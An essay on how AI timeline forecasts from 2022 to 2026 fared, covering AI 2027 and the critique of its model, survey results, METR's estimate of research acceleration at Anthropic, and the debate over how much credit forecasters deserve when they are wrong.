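Individual forecasters gave their own explanations. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on AI 2027, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU. He had been assuming that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates. He moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to 2050, a modest change given how strongly he described the error.

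In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) explains more specifically why his 2025 forecasts were wrong. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is more comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

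The explanation about percentages is more useful, because anyone can check it against other tests and it shows forecasters what to do differently. The trend explanation is also reasonable, but splitting the difference was a sensible bet given the evidence available in early 2025. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

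A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
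| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They overestimated both the SWE-bench score and public concern. Some had argued that AI companies train their models specifically for SWE-bench, that reasoning models suit software problems, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stayed so low. It concludes that forecasters shouldn't change their views much because of this miss, which may have been chance. Few people say they don't know why a forecast missed, but that is probably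 the best answer for an error of seven points.

The revenue miss comes with an excuse that we can test. The survey listed the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion a year, using an old figure for OpenAI. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which from the correct starting point gives

6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest came about because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, faster than most people had thought possible.

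On Cybench, many forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests would attract scrutiny. Others had assumed the problems were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Similarly, the tournament's individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued recent trends.

### What AI 2027 predicted

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become vastly superhuman during 2027. Alexander is the blogger who later explained why the biological anchors forecast missed.

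The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later. When AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. To see how the two measures can differ, suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years and the remaining 50% to later dates. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, because she gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then. Several newspapers later compared the team's old most likely year with its new median, and so overstated the delay.

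In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym went through the code behind the forecast. The model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which the time horizon for an 80% success rate started at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubled in 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time for *n* doublings was therefore

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

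This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting horizon. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the program's most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

The critic also objected that the model treated the 10% figure as certain, and that the curve in the public graph differed from the one in the code. One argument for accelerating progress was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. The critic pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was.

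Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct them. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged others to build a better model. At first they wrote that the criticisms would not change their median forecast much, but later they wrote that the criticisms might. In July Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

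The critic was right about the curve, but its worst faults concerned later years. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the curve gives about 2 hours 20 minutes for April 2026. By then the best models had reached three hours, according to Todd. The graph the group had shown the public was much steeper. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of only 25 minutes at 80% success. A commenter replied that the graph required four hours by December and correctly doubted that any model would get there in time.

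### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two men's medians back to 2018, with reasons for most of the changes. Together with the group's next update, it gives these dates for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrected errors; slower progress than expected |
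| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model, published in December |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in programming |

Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their forecasts in the summer of 2025 for different reasons. Lifland was correcting errors, though he also cited evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo was responding mainly to new evidence, and said he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt had been watching for a much larger jump.

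The forecasts moved later the following winter mostly because the forecasters had changed their model. Lifland had moved his to 2035 in November after seeing the changed model's early results. Kokotajlo also cited new evidence, saying that events were running somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had better measurements and three new models to consider. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

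Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That shortens his forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. Being impressed by one model is weak evidence about how long a horizon the job requires, so this part of the revision was mostly a change of judgment.

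In August 2026 the group changed its model again, because nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need. The new version relied mainly on how much AI was speeding up programmers, with time horizons and company revenue as alternative methods. The group's forecast dates became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for each, and the group acknowledged that existing views might have influenced such guesses.

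### A surprise in November

METR then examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. They had published their own model less than three months earlier, and even under its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

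All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments slowed development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters tried to explain the model's error but could not "come to strong conclusions". They then kept the model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and forecast from the rest, which gave a median of February 2027. Discarding the mismatched simulations is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound, but the surprise is also evidence against the model. If a rival model had given the same result a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio would be at least 5 to 1 in the rival's favour.

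They also tried several simpler calculations. Most extended a recent trend, such as how much of Anthropic's research AI could do, and gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The results are less independent than they look because several of the calculations rely on Anthropic's own figures for a period of unusually fast progress.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli estimated that AI caused under half of the speed-up. If AI caused half of a doubling, it multiplied the pace by about 1.4 (the square root of 2), and the model's miss was smaller than the group thought.

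Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model succeeded Cotra's, was unusually specific about what he had got wrong. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster, so he strongly expected automation to come sooner. He changed his mind less about whether automated research would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments might still slow it down.

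In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that much of the rush to earlier dates was overdue, because many people had failed to react to what AI companies had already reported. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that others were now overcorrecting.

### Is the world ahead of AI 2027 or behind it?

The group has also compared events with the scenario itself. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

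Individual measures varied widely around the average. In February the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while company revenue was at 80%. Revenue later overtook the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If METR's estimate is right, AI's effect on research had also moved ahead of the scenario, by five months as of November.

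This result is awkward for anyone who explained why AI 2027 was too fast. Correcting its mistakes moved Lifland's date later, but the group now thinks the forecast milestone will arrive close to the original most likely year. The mistakes were real, so correcting them was justified. But a model's mistakes can partly cancel out, as they did in Mitchell's climate projection, and removing some of them can make its forecast worse.

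### Sceptics who expected AI to stall

Around 2018, some people argued that training AI would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. Nobody would pay that much, they reasoned, so unless AGI arrived first, progress would stall and another AI winter would follow.

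No winter came. One person who remembered the argument later explained on a forum that OpenAI's figure was probably wrong and that compute had been doubling every six to ten months. Over seven years, this makes an enormous difference:

| Doubling time | Growth in seven years |
|---|---|
| 3.4 months | About 27 million times |
| 6 months | About 16,000 times |
| 10 months | About 340 times |

This is a good excuse because anyone can correct the wrong input and see that the predicted crisis disappears. The same person added that early estimates of how much AI gained from compute had been too low, a second error in the same direction.

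In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's economics exams. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of Caplan's exams before 2029. GPT-4 earned an A two months later. One possible excuse was that it had seen the published answers during training. Caplan did what few forecasters do and tested an excuse that would have helped him, by giving GPT-4 a new exam. It earned an A again, and he accepted that AI enthusiasts, who in his view had cried wolf for decades, were finally right.

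Other sceptics left less to check. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of rapid progress in mathematics that AI made the following year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Marcus was wrong, but many AI researchers had also expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

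Sceptics also deserve credit for what they got right, by the same standard applied to AI 2027. The commenter who doubted the four-hour horizon was correct. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. METR's results on judgment fit the sceptical view that AI improves fastest where a computer can mark the answers.

### Credit for being wrong

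In the forum exchange about the trillion-dollar training runs, another person replied that the argument had been good at the time, but that people who had predicted short timelines were right and deserved the credit. The first person agreed, and saw little sense in crediting people for "being wrong for legible reasons", meaning reasons that others can see and check.

This is right if credit means trust in the next forecast, since having relied on the bad compute figure is no reason to trust someone over people who were right. If it were, forecasters could build a reputation by documenting their mistakes well, without ever being right.

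Clearly explained reasoning deserves another kind of credit, though, because it helps other people find and understand mistakes. Someone outside the AI 2027 group could find the flaw in its curve only because the group had published its code. Epoch AI could examine why people underestimated revenue because 33 of them had written down their reasoning.

People who were right for reasons they never stated are also hard to judge, because some of them will have been lucky, especially if many people were guessing. For Kokotajlo, there is better evidence of skill than a single correct date. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and the approximate size of the largest training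 run in 2024. Its predictions about politics and culture were mostly wrong. This record should raise our confidence in his next technical forecast.

### Were the next forecasts better?

METR's November figure allows a rough comparison. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. If it had then doubled at a constant rate for 20 months, it would have reached these values:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
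|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Long-run trend before 2025 | 7 hours |
| 5.5 months | AI Futures Project's estimate before April 2026 | 12 hours |
| 4.5 months | Lifland, April 2026 | 22 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 32 hours |
| | Measured | 27 hours |

The two revised estimates lie on either side of the measured value, so the April 2026 revision was an improvement. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had already seen a year of the data by then, so most of the good fit comes from adjusting the estimates to known results rather than from predicting new ones. METR's new tasks also differ from the ones it used in 2025.

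Cotra's record is also encouraging. Her 2020 forecast was probably about twenty years too late, but she came third out of 421 in the survey about 2025, and her January forecast for 2026 is on course to be right. She may have learned from the earlier miss, or she may just be better at predicting one year ahead than thirty, which is much easier.

Lifland's record shows a different problem, which is that his median kept moving earlier. Between 2021 and April 2025 it went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have been earlier only about 3% of the time. A forecaster who can expect to choose an earlier date next time should choose it now. Lifland has since moved his median later and then earlier, which is a healthier pattern. He has also admitted that he forgot why he made two of his changes, so nobody can judge whether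 his reasons were good.

Success at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks from AI or other sources. More of its questions will resolve in 2030. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, so both groups can claim a similarly good record.

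Almost all the forecasts that have resolved concern test scores, time horizons and revenue over one to three years, and many were graded by the people who made them. No forecast of AGI made since 2022 has come true, and few have reached their stated dates. The AI Futures Project's November forecast and a sceptic's *my ai predictions for 2027* will be among the first to do so. The sceptic looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, and a member of the AI 2027 team replied that they all expected AGI later than 2027 too. By November 2026, the team gave AI that could do all office work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.
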